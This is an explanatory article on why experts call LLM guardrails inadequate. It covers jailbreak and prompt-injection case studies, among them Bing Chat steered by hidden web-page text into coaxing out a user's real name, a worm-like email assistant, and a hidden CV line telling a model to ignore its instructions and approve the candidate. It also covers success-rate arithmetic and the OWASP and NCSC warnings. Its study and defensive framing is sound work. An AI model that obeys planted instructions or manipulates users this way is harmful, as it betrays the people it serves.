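# Security experts on the inadequacy of LLM guardrails: the warnings since 2023 and the evidence behind them

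## What guardrails are and what it means to call them inadequate

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. On its own, it will write a phishing email about as readily as a birthday poem. Guardrails are measures meant to stop it from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. Since 2023, security researchers, government agencies and eventually the developers themselves have said that people can bypass them. How alarming that is depends a good deal on which guardrail the speaker means and what "inadequate" means.

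The word "guardrail" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it means a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the word this way in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison based on tests from early 2025, and calls the model's own training "alignment". *SoK*, a survey of defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. The wide sense also includes the model's training and the developer's written instructions. It better suits the question of whether guardrails are adequate, because a user who gets a forbidden answer has got past all of these protections.

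### One request, five layers

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot how to get into a wireless router without the password. The router may be her own or her neighbour's.

The developer's software always puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words when it sends them to the model. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of Operator, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and the software developer Simon Willison published long extracts. Its plain-English instructions were to ask the user before any purchase or deletion, distrust instructions on web pages, and leave CAPTCHAs to the user. A system prompt cannot block anything by itself, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

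An input filter checks text before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate program, usually a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories), that either allows the text or blocks it. If it blocks the text, the user gets a stock apology and the main model never runs. Some filters examine a single message. Others examine the conversation so far, which helps catch a user who spreads a forbidden request over several harmless-looking turns. Neither kind can verify facts outside the conversation, such as who owns the router a user is asking about.

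If the question passes, the model answers or declines. Developers train it to decline certain requests. The model generates a refusal the same way as any other reply, based on the same mixture of system prompt and conversation, with no separate checkpoint at this stage.

An output filter then checks the model's answer, which the input filter could not do, so it can still block burglary instructions drawn out by an innocent-looking question. In Unit 42's tests, output filters blocked at most 2 of 123 malicious prompts on any platform, partly because in many cases the model had already refused and left nothing to block.

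Account monitoring comes later and concerns the user more than the answer. Software and staff search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customer data for 30 days for this purpose with its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The findings can also affect the earlier layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of requests about hacking. Someone who has spent the week asking about other people's networks may therefore get a different reply to the router question.

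Wang and colleagues formally define a successful attack as one where the filter returns "allow" and a judge (in practice often another classifier) still finds the model's response harmful. A test of the model alone checks only the second condition. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production filters, and OpenAI states that the tests measure one of several layers.

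### Who is attacking whom

Public debate runs together two problems that have different victims.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its guardrails forbid. Willison quotes the journalist Ashlee Vance on a user called HudZah, who wanted Claude's help in building a nuclear fusor, a hobbyist's fusion device. HudZah gave Claude parts lists, sections of books and emails from other hobbyists, and kept asking, moving from general questions to specific ones. Claude eventually gave him detailed guidance, without his needing a secret string of characters.

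In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is a third party who has planted text where the model will process it. The security blog Insinuator (2025) describes a harmless test in which testers sent an email to an inbox that an AI assistant summarised. The email asked any assistant summarising it to include the word "duck", and the word appeared in the summary that the inbox's owner had requested. The testers then went on to steal emails.

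Willison (2024) objected to the confusion in a post entitled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by how developers build an application. An attack is prompt injection only if the application combines a developer's trusted instructions with somebody else's untrusted text and the model processes them as a single stream. Jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety measures.

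The difference matters because guardrails against one may do nothing about the other. A filter that looks for dangerous topics finds none in that email, since the word "duck" is not forbidden, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has nothing to refuse. Account monitoring watches the victim's account rather than the attacker.

Official bodies have helped to blur the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection. In January 2024 Willison complained that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had classed jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. An earlier blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defined prompt injection as something a user does to make a model misbehave. In December 2025 *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, described the "indirect" form, in which an attacker with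 no access to the system writes something that the system later processes. The security vendor Pillar Security reports that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's top ten for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted text and some cases fall between the two. OpenAI, for instance, uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. But a vendor that promises to stop "prompt injection" may mean any of these things.

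### What a success rate measures

The usual measure of a guardrail is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attempted goals, that succeed under stated rules. Wang and colleagues also measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Both are needed because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Unit 42 ran 1,000 harmless prompts through the filters of three cloud platforms, each at its strictest setting. The input filters blocked 0.1% of the prompts on one platform, 0.6% on another and 13.1% on the third, where most of the blocked prompts were math questions.

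Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then still receives only harmless answers, but ordinary users have more of their harmless requests refused.

The stated rules of a test affect the result as much as the guardrail does. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces, and researchers have repeatedly used such attacks to break defences that had looked sound against a fixed list. Even two adaptive attacks can give very different figures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter around a small, older open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download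 and alter. The filter cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but another attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, but how wide depends on the rules of the test. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter, it counted a method as universal only if the method drew detailed answers to all ten of its questions. Willison was reasonably disappointed by this requirement, since a method that unlocked only some of the ten would still have exposed a worrying gap.

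A guardrail's failure rate per attempt can mislead readers because an attacker can try many times. If a guardrail lets through 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This probability passes one half at the 69th attempt and reaches about 99.3% at the 500th. To keep the risk over 500 attempts to 1%, a defender would need a failure rate of about one in 50,000 per attempt.

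OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's automated tests. By the same arithmetic, 500 independent attempts of the same quality would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison made this point in May 2025 about an Anthropic model that stopped 89% of such attacks: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." For jailbreaks that run over several turns, OpenAI now also reports a stricter score, under which the model passes only if it withstands every one of *n* attempts.

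The 99.3% figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent draws with the same odds. One reason is that some requests are easier to get answered than others. If the 1% average came from one forbidden request in a hundred that always succeeds and ninety-nine that never do, an attacker who wants one of the ninety-nine could try 500 times and get nowhere. Real attempts fall somewhere between this extreme and the formula. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an unprotected model, the two lists of requests that succeeded had a correlation of 0.62, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical lists.

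Attackers also learn from failure, which improves their odds over repeated attempts, though defenders lower those odds again by responding. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so logs of failed attempts can expose the attacker early, and a flagged account may face stricter refusals by attempt 500. Once someone finds a method that works, they can publish it, and the next person may need only one attempt.

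Layers invite the same mistake. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact expression for two filters that check the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ at 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both filters, so the second filter still helps, but much less than multiplying p₁ by p₂ would suggest. In their own stack of seven safeguards, estimates of how many attacks would get through, based on measuring each layer separately, were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. Their models were small and several years old, so the figures may not carry over to a 2026 product, although the algebra still applies.

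### Four claims in one word

A security expert who calls guardrails inadequate may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, calling a guardrail inadequate means that someone can bypass it. A single working demonstration proves this, and developers concede it in advance. Anthropic, for example, writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

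The further claim that someone can do so easily needs evidence that it takes little time, money or skill. A bypass that took a team of specialists months and one that a teenager copied from a forum are equally good proof that the guardrail can fail, but only the forum copy shows that it can fail easily. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that separates the difficulty of obtaining a technique from the effort of turning it into a working attack. This distinction is useful because publication can suddenly make a technique easy to obtain. The scale also scores breadth, the number of different tasks that one technique unlocks.

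Another claim is that bypassing the guardrail causes harm that would not otherwise occur. Testing it requires a comparison with what the attacker could have done anyway, which Anthropic's scale calls capability gain. The scale's example is Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, although the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. The criterion may be valid, but it suits a company whose product has been bypassed, so the choice of comparison matters. Prompt injection usually gives the attacker a larger gain, because a stranger who sends an email starts with no access to the recipient's files. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with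 direct control of the model's tools.

Finally, "inadequate" can mean that the guardrail cannot be the only barrier. Whether that is true depends on the stakes as much as on the guardrail. A failure rate of 1% may be tolerable in a recipe chatbot that is supposed to avoid politics, but intolerable in an agent (a model that can act through tools) with access to a bank account. The claim holds if bypasses are possible and a single one would do too much harm, even if bypasses are difficult and rare. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Anthropic agrees that no single mechanism suffices, and combines classifiers, training, access controls and monitoring, an approach known as defence in depth. David C puts more weight on deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model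 outputs.

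## The warnings from 2023 to 2026

By mid-September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, security specialists had made most of the arguments that are still central to this dispute. The main changes over the next four years were in who was willing to repeat those arguments and how firmly.

### How prompt injection got its name

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, a small AI-security company, emailed OpenAI about a fault in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI then rented to software developers. Preamble's staff had found that text they gave the model to classify could contain instructions that the model would follow. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged the email within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the fault private until 22 September, as researchers often do to give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw.

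Because of the delay, Preamble lost the chance to name its discovery. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, gives the same order of events and identifies Jon Cefalu as the person who reported the flaw in May. Preamble's later company history, *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, credits Willison with the name but claims that the firm discovered the flaw and proposed a remedy, which was to divide the model's input into trusted and untrusted parts.

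Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a developer builds a command by pasting in text that a visitor typed, such as a username, an attacker can enter a command to delete the table of users instead. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but said he had no idea whether anyone could build it. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

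He was pessimistic within the week. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) pointed out that no number of tests can rule out a phrasing that nobody has thought of. A new version of a model may also react differently to the same words, so a developer who upgrades has to test the defences again. An attacker needs no programming skills, only the ability to write a sentence in a human language. Strangers had just demonstrated this by getting a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which replied to posts about remote work, to threaten to overthrow the president.

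The only damage was embarrassment. Preamble itself says that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, when the models were limited and isolated.

### August 2023

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023) published its first ranking of risks to language-model applications on 1 August 2023 and put prompt injection at the top. OWASP is a non-profit best known for a similar list of flaws in web applications. The founder of the new list recalls in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book, that he asked ChatGPT to draft one in the style of the old list and sent the result to one of OWASP's founders. A team of nearly 500 people, of whom more than 125 contributed actively, then wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting.

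In its revised October edition, OWASP (2023) explained that because language models do not separate instructions from outside data, there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". Most of the measures it recommended lie outside the model. It advised developers to give the model as few permissions as it needs, have the user approve actions such as sending or deleting email, and treat the model as they would an untrusted user. OWASP counts jailbreaking as the direct form of prompt injection, so the first entry on its list covers both problems.

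The month's second event was a White House-backed public contest whose results do not fit a pattern of steadily growing alarm. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make chatbots misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the model suppliers. CyberScoop reported that the contest had exposed "wide gaps in the safety systems" of models then on the market.

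The organisers published their own figures in 2024, and these were more favourable to the chatbots. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, contestants made 580 attempts at the well-known trick of telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and all failed. Familiar role-playing tricks mostly failed too. Judges accepted 20% of the submissions that tried to get a chatbot to excuse human-rights violations, compared with 76% of those that tried to get it to do faulty maths. But more than half of the submissions succeeded in the challenges to extract a hidden credit card number or gain administrator permissions.

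None of these percentages is a failure rate per attempt. The contest produced more than 17,000 conversations, but the judges saw only 2,702 submissions, presumably the ones contestants thought had worked. The mixture of models also makes the figures harder to use. According to the organisers' executive summary, reproduced in full in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra safety layers, but the published data do not show which was which.

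The summary also lists role play and requests for a story among the most successful strategies, which seems to conflict with the failure of the role-playing tricks. The most likely explanation is that developers had trained their models against the well-known versions, while the successful prompts looked like ordinary use. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots that agree with a user's false assumptions. Some of her co-authors worked for Google and Cohere, which had supplied models to the contest.

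The NCSC published two blog posts on 30 August. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that no surefire mitigation existed yet. He gave the example of a bank with an AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads the hidden instructions among her transactions and sends her money to the attacker. He advised treating the technology like software still in testing, which a sensible organisation might not allow to make transactions for its customers, and designing each system so that its owner can accept the worst thing the model is permitted to do. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R agreed that no failsafe measure existed and suggested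 putting a rules-based system on top of the model to stop damaging actions.

Neither post says that prompt injection could be "the SQL injection of the future", though vendors have since credited the agency with that line. The phrase appears in a headline from the security company ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. Two years later, Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) attributed the phrase to the NCSC and added that the agency had since realised things were even worse.

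When David C argued in December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection was dangerous, he was extending his earlier view, so the agency was not simply correcting itself. In 2023 he had mentioned SQL injection almost as a contrast with language models, describing it as an attack that the profession understands and now sees far less often. He suggested that testing language models might need techniques closer to social engineering, the art of manipulating people.

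### 2024: governments test the models

In January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which described the known mitigations and their limits. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist and co-author, said in the agency's announcement that securing AI still involved unsolved theoretical problems, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil. His statement went further than that of the NCSC's Martin R, who had written that no failsafe measure existed "at present", which left open the possibility that somebody would soon invent one.

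Earlier official warnings had rested on reasoning and other people's demonstrations, but the British government then began to test models itself. In November 2023 ministers launched the AI Safety Institute (2024), which describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. In May 2024 the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a report on five language models already in public use. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the main finding: "All tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Some models gave harmful answers even when the testers made no particular effort to bypass the safeguards.

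The institute's researchers checked whether each model agreed to help and whether its answers were correct and complete. The second check was sensible, since a nonsensical answer is of little use to an attacker. But the institute identified the models only by colours, so an outsider cannot tell which companies had the weakest safeguards or whether they later improved them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) reports four vulnerable chatbots. The institute may have left the fifth model out of its jailbreak tests.

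The institute's finding and the 580 failures at DEF CON can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Many of the DEF CON contestants were members of the public trying tricks that developers had already seen, whereas the institute's testers were specialists who could choose methods that worked. "Basic" here means simple to carry out, not necessarily simple to discover, but the institute's claim is still much more worrying than the NCSC's.

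At about the same time, developers were beginning to publish attacks on their own products. Anthropic described "many-shot jailbreaking", which exploits newer models' capacity for very long conversations. Cem Anil of Anthropic wrote, in an email quoted in the ITPro Today article, that language models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. He wanted to stress-test the safeguards before that changed. Calling a model "vulnerable" in 2024 therefore implied much less serious consequences than it does for models that can find and exploit software flaws.

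In November 2024 OWASP (2024) released its second edition, with prompt injection still in first place.

### 2025 and 2026: "may never"

OpenAI made its clearest concession in October 2025, when Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. He did so in a long Twitter post within days of the launch of Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. A browser agent is roughly a real version of the NCSC's imaginary bank assistant, because it processes web pages written by strangers and can act in the accounts where its user is logged in. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the earlier launch announcement had mostly referred readers to a document about a previous product.

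An admission like this deserves more weight than a warning from a competitor, because the person making it has a product to defend. But OpenAI risked fairly little by making it, since Stuckey's post prepared users for failures that would have come to light anyway, and the company kept Atlas on the market. Anthropic has similarly admitted that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

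In December David C wrote about prompt injection for the NCSC again, and his position had hardened, though he still hedged it. In 2023 he had written that prompt injection "may simply be" inherent. Now he thought it "very possible" that the problem "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He told security teams that no product would remove the remaining risk, and warned readers to beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

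The press coverage was less careful. Malwarebytes' headline changed "totally mitigated" to "fixed". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported him as arguing that detecting attacks and training models to resist them were "doomed to failure". But he had called this a vibrant area of research and recommended some of the techniques as ways to make attacks harder. A reader who saw only the headlines would wrongly think that the British government had given up on guardrails.

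In May 2026, Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the broadest claim of agreement. He told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that everyone in the field recognises that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". He said determined people can get past them, "sometimes without significant effort". Paruul Maheshwary, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that Claude's protections consist of many layers and that bypassing one does not bypass the others. This did not contradict Fredrikson, since Maheshwary did not deny that people get past individual layers.

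The companies' actions that spring may be better evidence than their statements to reporters. A month before the article appeared, Anthropic had limited the release of its model Claude Mythos to a few organisations because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI announced a similar restriction soon after. Either company would have had much less reason to turn away paying customers if it had been confident that its guardrails would keep attackers from using those skills.

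OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its LLM Top 10 in early August 2026. Practitioners again voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but this time OWASP checked their opinion against records of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on the incidents alone.

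Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but if defensive effort keeps the count low, some defences must be working, which is a problem for anyone who cites the ranking as proof that defences are failing. The defences that work may be limits on what the model can do, rather than guardrails that keep it from being fooled.

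There are also less flattering explanations. A vulnerability database lists flaws in particular products, so a trick that works on language models in general may never get an entry. A victim whose assistant has forwarded an email may never find out. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. They do show that practitioners' fears are a poor guide to the public record. The mismatch goes both ways, since misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incidents.

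OWASP's advice had also become blunter. In 2023 it told developers they could not count on prevention within the model. Its 2026 advice, as Invicti quotes it, was "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It told developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

### Whether the experts agree

One way to check Fredrikson's claim about the opinion of "everyone in the field" would be to ask a representative sample of security professionals whether they consider guardrails adequate. OWASP's voters instead compared risks with one another, so a voter who thought guardrails worked rather well could still put prompt injection first, as the worst of ten manageable problems. The voters also chose to join a project about the security of language models, and people who think the danger is overblown are less likely to volunteer.

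Any consensus must therefore be inferred from other evidence. Government agencies in Britain and the United States have taken similar positions. Researchers at three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote a paper together in 2025 in which they broke a series of published defences. Developers have also made admissions that reflect poorly on their own products. The table lists the main warnings, what each speaker claimed about guardrails, and what the speaker stood to gain.

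| Date | Who | What "inadequate" meant | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2023 | OWASP | People can bypass them; they cannot be the only barrier | Contributors include staff of AI and security companies |
| August 2023 | David C and Martin R, NCSC | People can bypass them; they cannot be the only barrier | None |
| May 2024 | AI Security Institute | People can bypass them easily | None |
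| October 2025 | Stuckey, OpenAI | People can bypass them | OpenAI makes the browser in question |
| December 2025 | David C, NCSC | They cannot be the only barrier, perhaps permanently | None |
| May 2026 | Fredrikson | People can bypass them, sometimes easily | Runs a company that helps others secure AI |
| August 2026 | OWASP | They cannot be the only barrier | As in 2023, with industry sponsors |

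Few claims in this field have firmer agreement than the claim that people can bypass guardrails, though it is also the one that least needs the support of expert opinion. Experts also widely agree that guardrails cannot be the only barrier, and Anthropic assumes this when it defends its layers. It is less settled whether guardrails are easy to bypass. The institute's test supports that claim for at least four unnamed models in 2024, but the result should not be applied to the products of 2026 without new measurements.

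None of the speakers in the table shows that a bypass leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened. The New York Times article comes closest. It lists consequences ranging from conspiracy theories to an international cyberattack, but does not compare them with what the same people could have done without the model. OWASP's incident records are the closest to a systematic check of whether bypasses cause additional harm, and for prompt injection they suggest that they do not.

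The warnings are also not fully independent, because a small group of people who cite one another has done much of the thinking behind them. The outside expert whom Infosecurity Magazine quoted in support of the NCSC in December 2025 was Steve Wilson, chief AI officer of the security company Exabeam, who also led OWASP's project. David C's post that month cites OWASP's ranking, links to Willison and thanks Johann Rehberger. Six of the twelve references under prompt injection in OWASP's 2023 list are by Rehberger or by Kai Greshake and his colleagues. This overlap matters little for the claim that bypasses exist, which anyone can check, but a shared assumption could mislead the whole group in its predictions.

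Many participants in this debate have commercial interests. The New York Times article quotes five people by name, all of whom work for companies. Fredrikson runs Gray Swan AI, three others founded or run AI or security firms, and the fifth speaks for Anthropic. OWASP welcomed additional industry sponsors in a September 2026 announcement. Preamble wants recognition for discovering the problem and also sells protection against it.

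The interests do not all favour the same conclusion, however. A company that sells guardrails needs customers to believe that the danger is serious and that its product can reduce it, so it gains nothing from telling them that the problem is insoluble. A company that sells monitoring can be more pessimistic about guardrails without harming its sales. Wilson, whose employer sells monitoring, told Infosecurity Magazine that security would come from monitoring and containment and "not from magical layers of protection". He may well be right, but he is not neutral. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute have no product to sell and are among the sternest critics in the table, which is a good reason to think that the basic warning is more than marketing.

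The experts disagree mainly about how long the weakness will last. Fredrikson expects guardrails to remain a challenge "for some time", which is compatible with a solution in ten years. David C suspects that prompt injection will never go away, while in 2022 Willison still hoped that developers would find a clean way to separate instructions from data. The failures of today's guardrails don't show which forecast is right, because immature engineering and the design of language models would produce the same evidence.

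## The view that the weakness is built into language models

People who expect the weakness to be permanent need an argument about how language models work. A list of broken guardrails isn't enough, because better engineering might have saved any of them. The best-known argument is informal and concerns prompt injection. Computer scientists have added formal arguments, mostly about jailbreaks, which vary a good deal in quality.

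### One stream of text

The standard defence against SQL injection is a parameterised query. When a candidate registers on a recruitment website, the site sends the database a command with a gap where her surname belongs. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so the surname cannot change what the command does. If she types a database command instead of her name, the database stores it as her surname and does not run it.

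Now suppose that the recruiter uses a language model to read CVs, an example from David C's NCSC article of December 2025. The recruiter's software combines an instruction, "score this CV against our requirements", with the CV in a single prompt. One candidate has added a line that the recruiter cannot see, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the whole prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It does not separate tokens it should obey from tokens it should only read. If an approval is the most likely continuation, the model writes one, and the software processes it as a genuine score.

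The developer can put markers around the CV to show where the data begins and ends. David C agrees that this makes the attack harder, but the markers are only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them as data.

He therefore suggests that security teams treat prompt injection as a case of an older idea, the "confused deputy", rather than as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. In the example, the model is the deputy, because it can put a candidate on the interview list and the candidate can't. Developers can usually fix this in ordinary software, for instance by making the program check who is behind each request. A language model can't do this reliably, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's as one text. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".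 He concludes that developers can't remove the flaw but can reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, mainly through the design of the surrounding system.

David C's worry is partly based on the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then, developers had built databases into many websites and protected few of them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Developers are now adding language models to most applications in much the same way. The websites eventually recovered because their owners could adopt a complete fix, but if he is right, no equivalent exists for language-model applications.

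In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) makes a similar argument by comparing language models to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as customers' voices. Anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into a pay phone could make free calls, and the hacker John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change its signals, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of fraud altogether until the 1980s, when a new system moved the control signals to a separate channel. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, draws the same comparison.

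Schneier doubts that anyone can split a language model in this way, because its users want the text they supply to change what it does. When an employee asks her AI assistant to carry out a list of tasks her manager has emailed, the assistant has to treat the email as instructions, but it must not do the same with a list from a stranger. If a developer made the assistant treat all email as data, it could no longer carry out the manager's tasks.

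The telephone weakness was eventually fixed, and Schneier expects the same for language models. He writes that some researcher will one day work out how to separate the two paths. He thinks the weakness is built into the present design, not into every possible language model.

### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the missing boundary could be exploited in practice. Their main target in February 2023 was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user could open it beside a web page and ask about the page, so the researchers hid instructions from human readers in their own pages, and Bing Chat followed them. It ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak into the chat box, but the same sort of text worked when it came from a page.

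In one test, the hidden text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist and asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans, work, and finally whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to follow a link that contained the name in disguised form, which would have delivered it to an attacker. The hidden text had not included any of these tactics. In another test, on a mock email assistant the researchers had built, an incoming message made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, as a computer worm does.

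Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, and they kept the hidden text on their own machines to avoid harming anyone. Some attacks were fragile. Instructions aimed at GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. But the researchers report that the attack texts often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little they had refined the texts.

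The researchers also explain why a developer can't simply filter instructions out of incoming text. Attackers can disguise an instruction by encoding it, and they got an encoded one to work on Bing Chat. A filter capable of decoding the instruction might also follow it, while a simpler filter is less likely to be hijacked but may miss the disguise. Schneier similarly complains that a developer who guards one language model with another has two to protect. The problem is perhaps less severe than it sounds, because a classifier that can only answer "allow" or "block" gives an attacker little to take over. The attacker can still try to fool it into answering "allow".

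### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers reply that if a model can learn to refuse a request, it can presumably learn to rank instructions by their source. They label each part of the prompt as coming from the system prompt, the user or an outside document. They then train the model on examples in which a lower-ranked part contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked part. A model trained this way should score the CV and ignore the line about approving it.

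David C lists this training among the current lines of research, but describes it as an attempt to "overlay a concept" of instruction and data on a technology that does not distinguish them. The trained model still predicts the next token from the whole text, and it follows the ranking only as a tendency in its predictions. A developer can confirm by reading the code that a parameterised query protects the database against every possible surname, but no one can confirm by reading a model's parameters that it will ignore instructions in every possible CV.

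He is right that training provides no guarantee, but we can't infer from this how often a model will be confused. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and real attackers can keep trying, but that result would still be hard to explain if the lack of a boundary left models helpless.

People also lack a built-in way to separate instructions from data, as parameterised queries do for databases. One reader of Schneier's essay asked whether anyone could ever trust a human assistant, since people fall for tricks too. Schneier replied that we trust human assistants enough for the role we give them, and that we have thousands of years' experience of the mistakes they make, whereas AI assistants are new and still changing. His answer seems fair. A human recruiter who found the hidden line would probably reject the candidate, and models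 may become equally hard to fool. Even then, a trick that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on all of them, unlike a trick that works on one recruiter.

### Rare behaviour and the prompts that revive it

A perfect boundary between instructions and data would protect the recruiter but do little to stop jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the instructions come from the user, who is entitled to give them, and the guardrail has to identify which ones to refuse.

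Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make a model refuse reliably. They treat the model as a mixture of two imaginary writers, one who behaves badly (P₋) and one who behaves well (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

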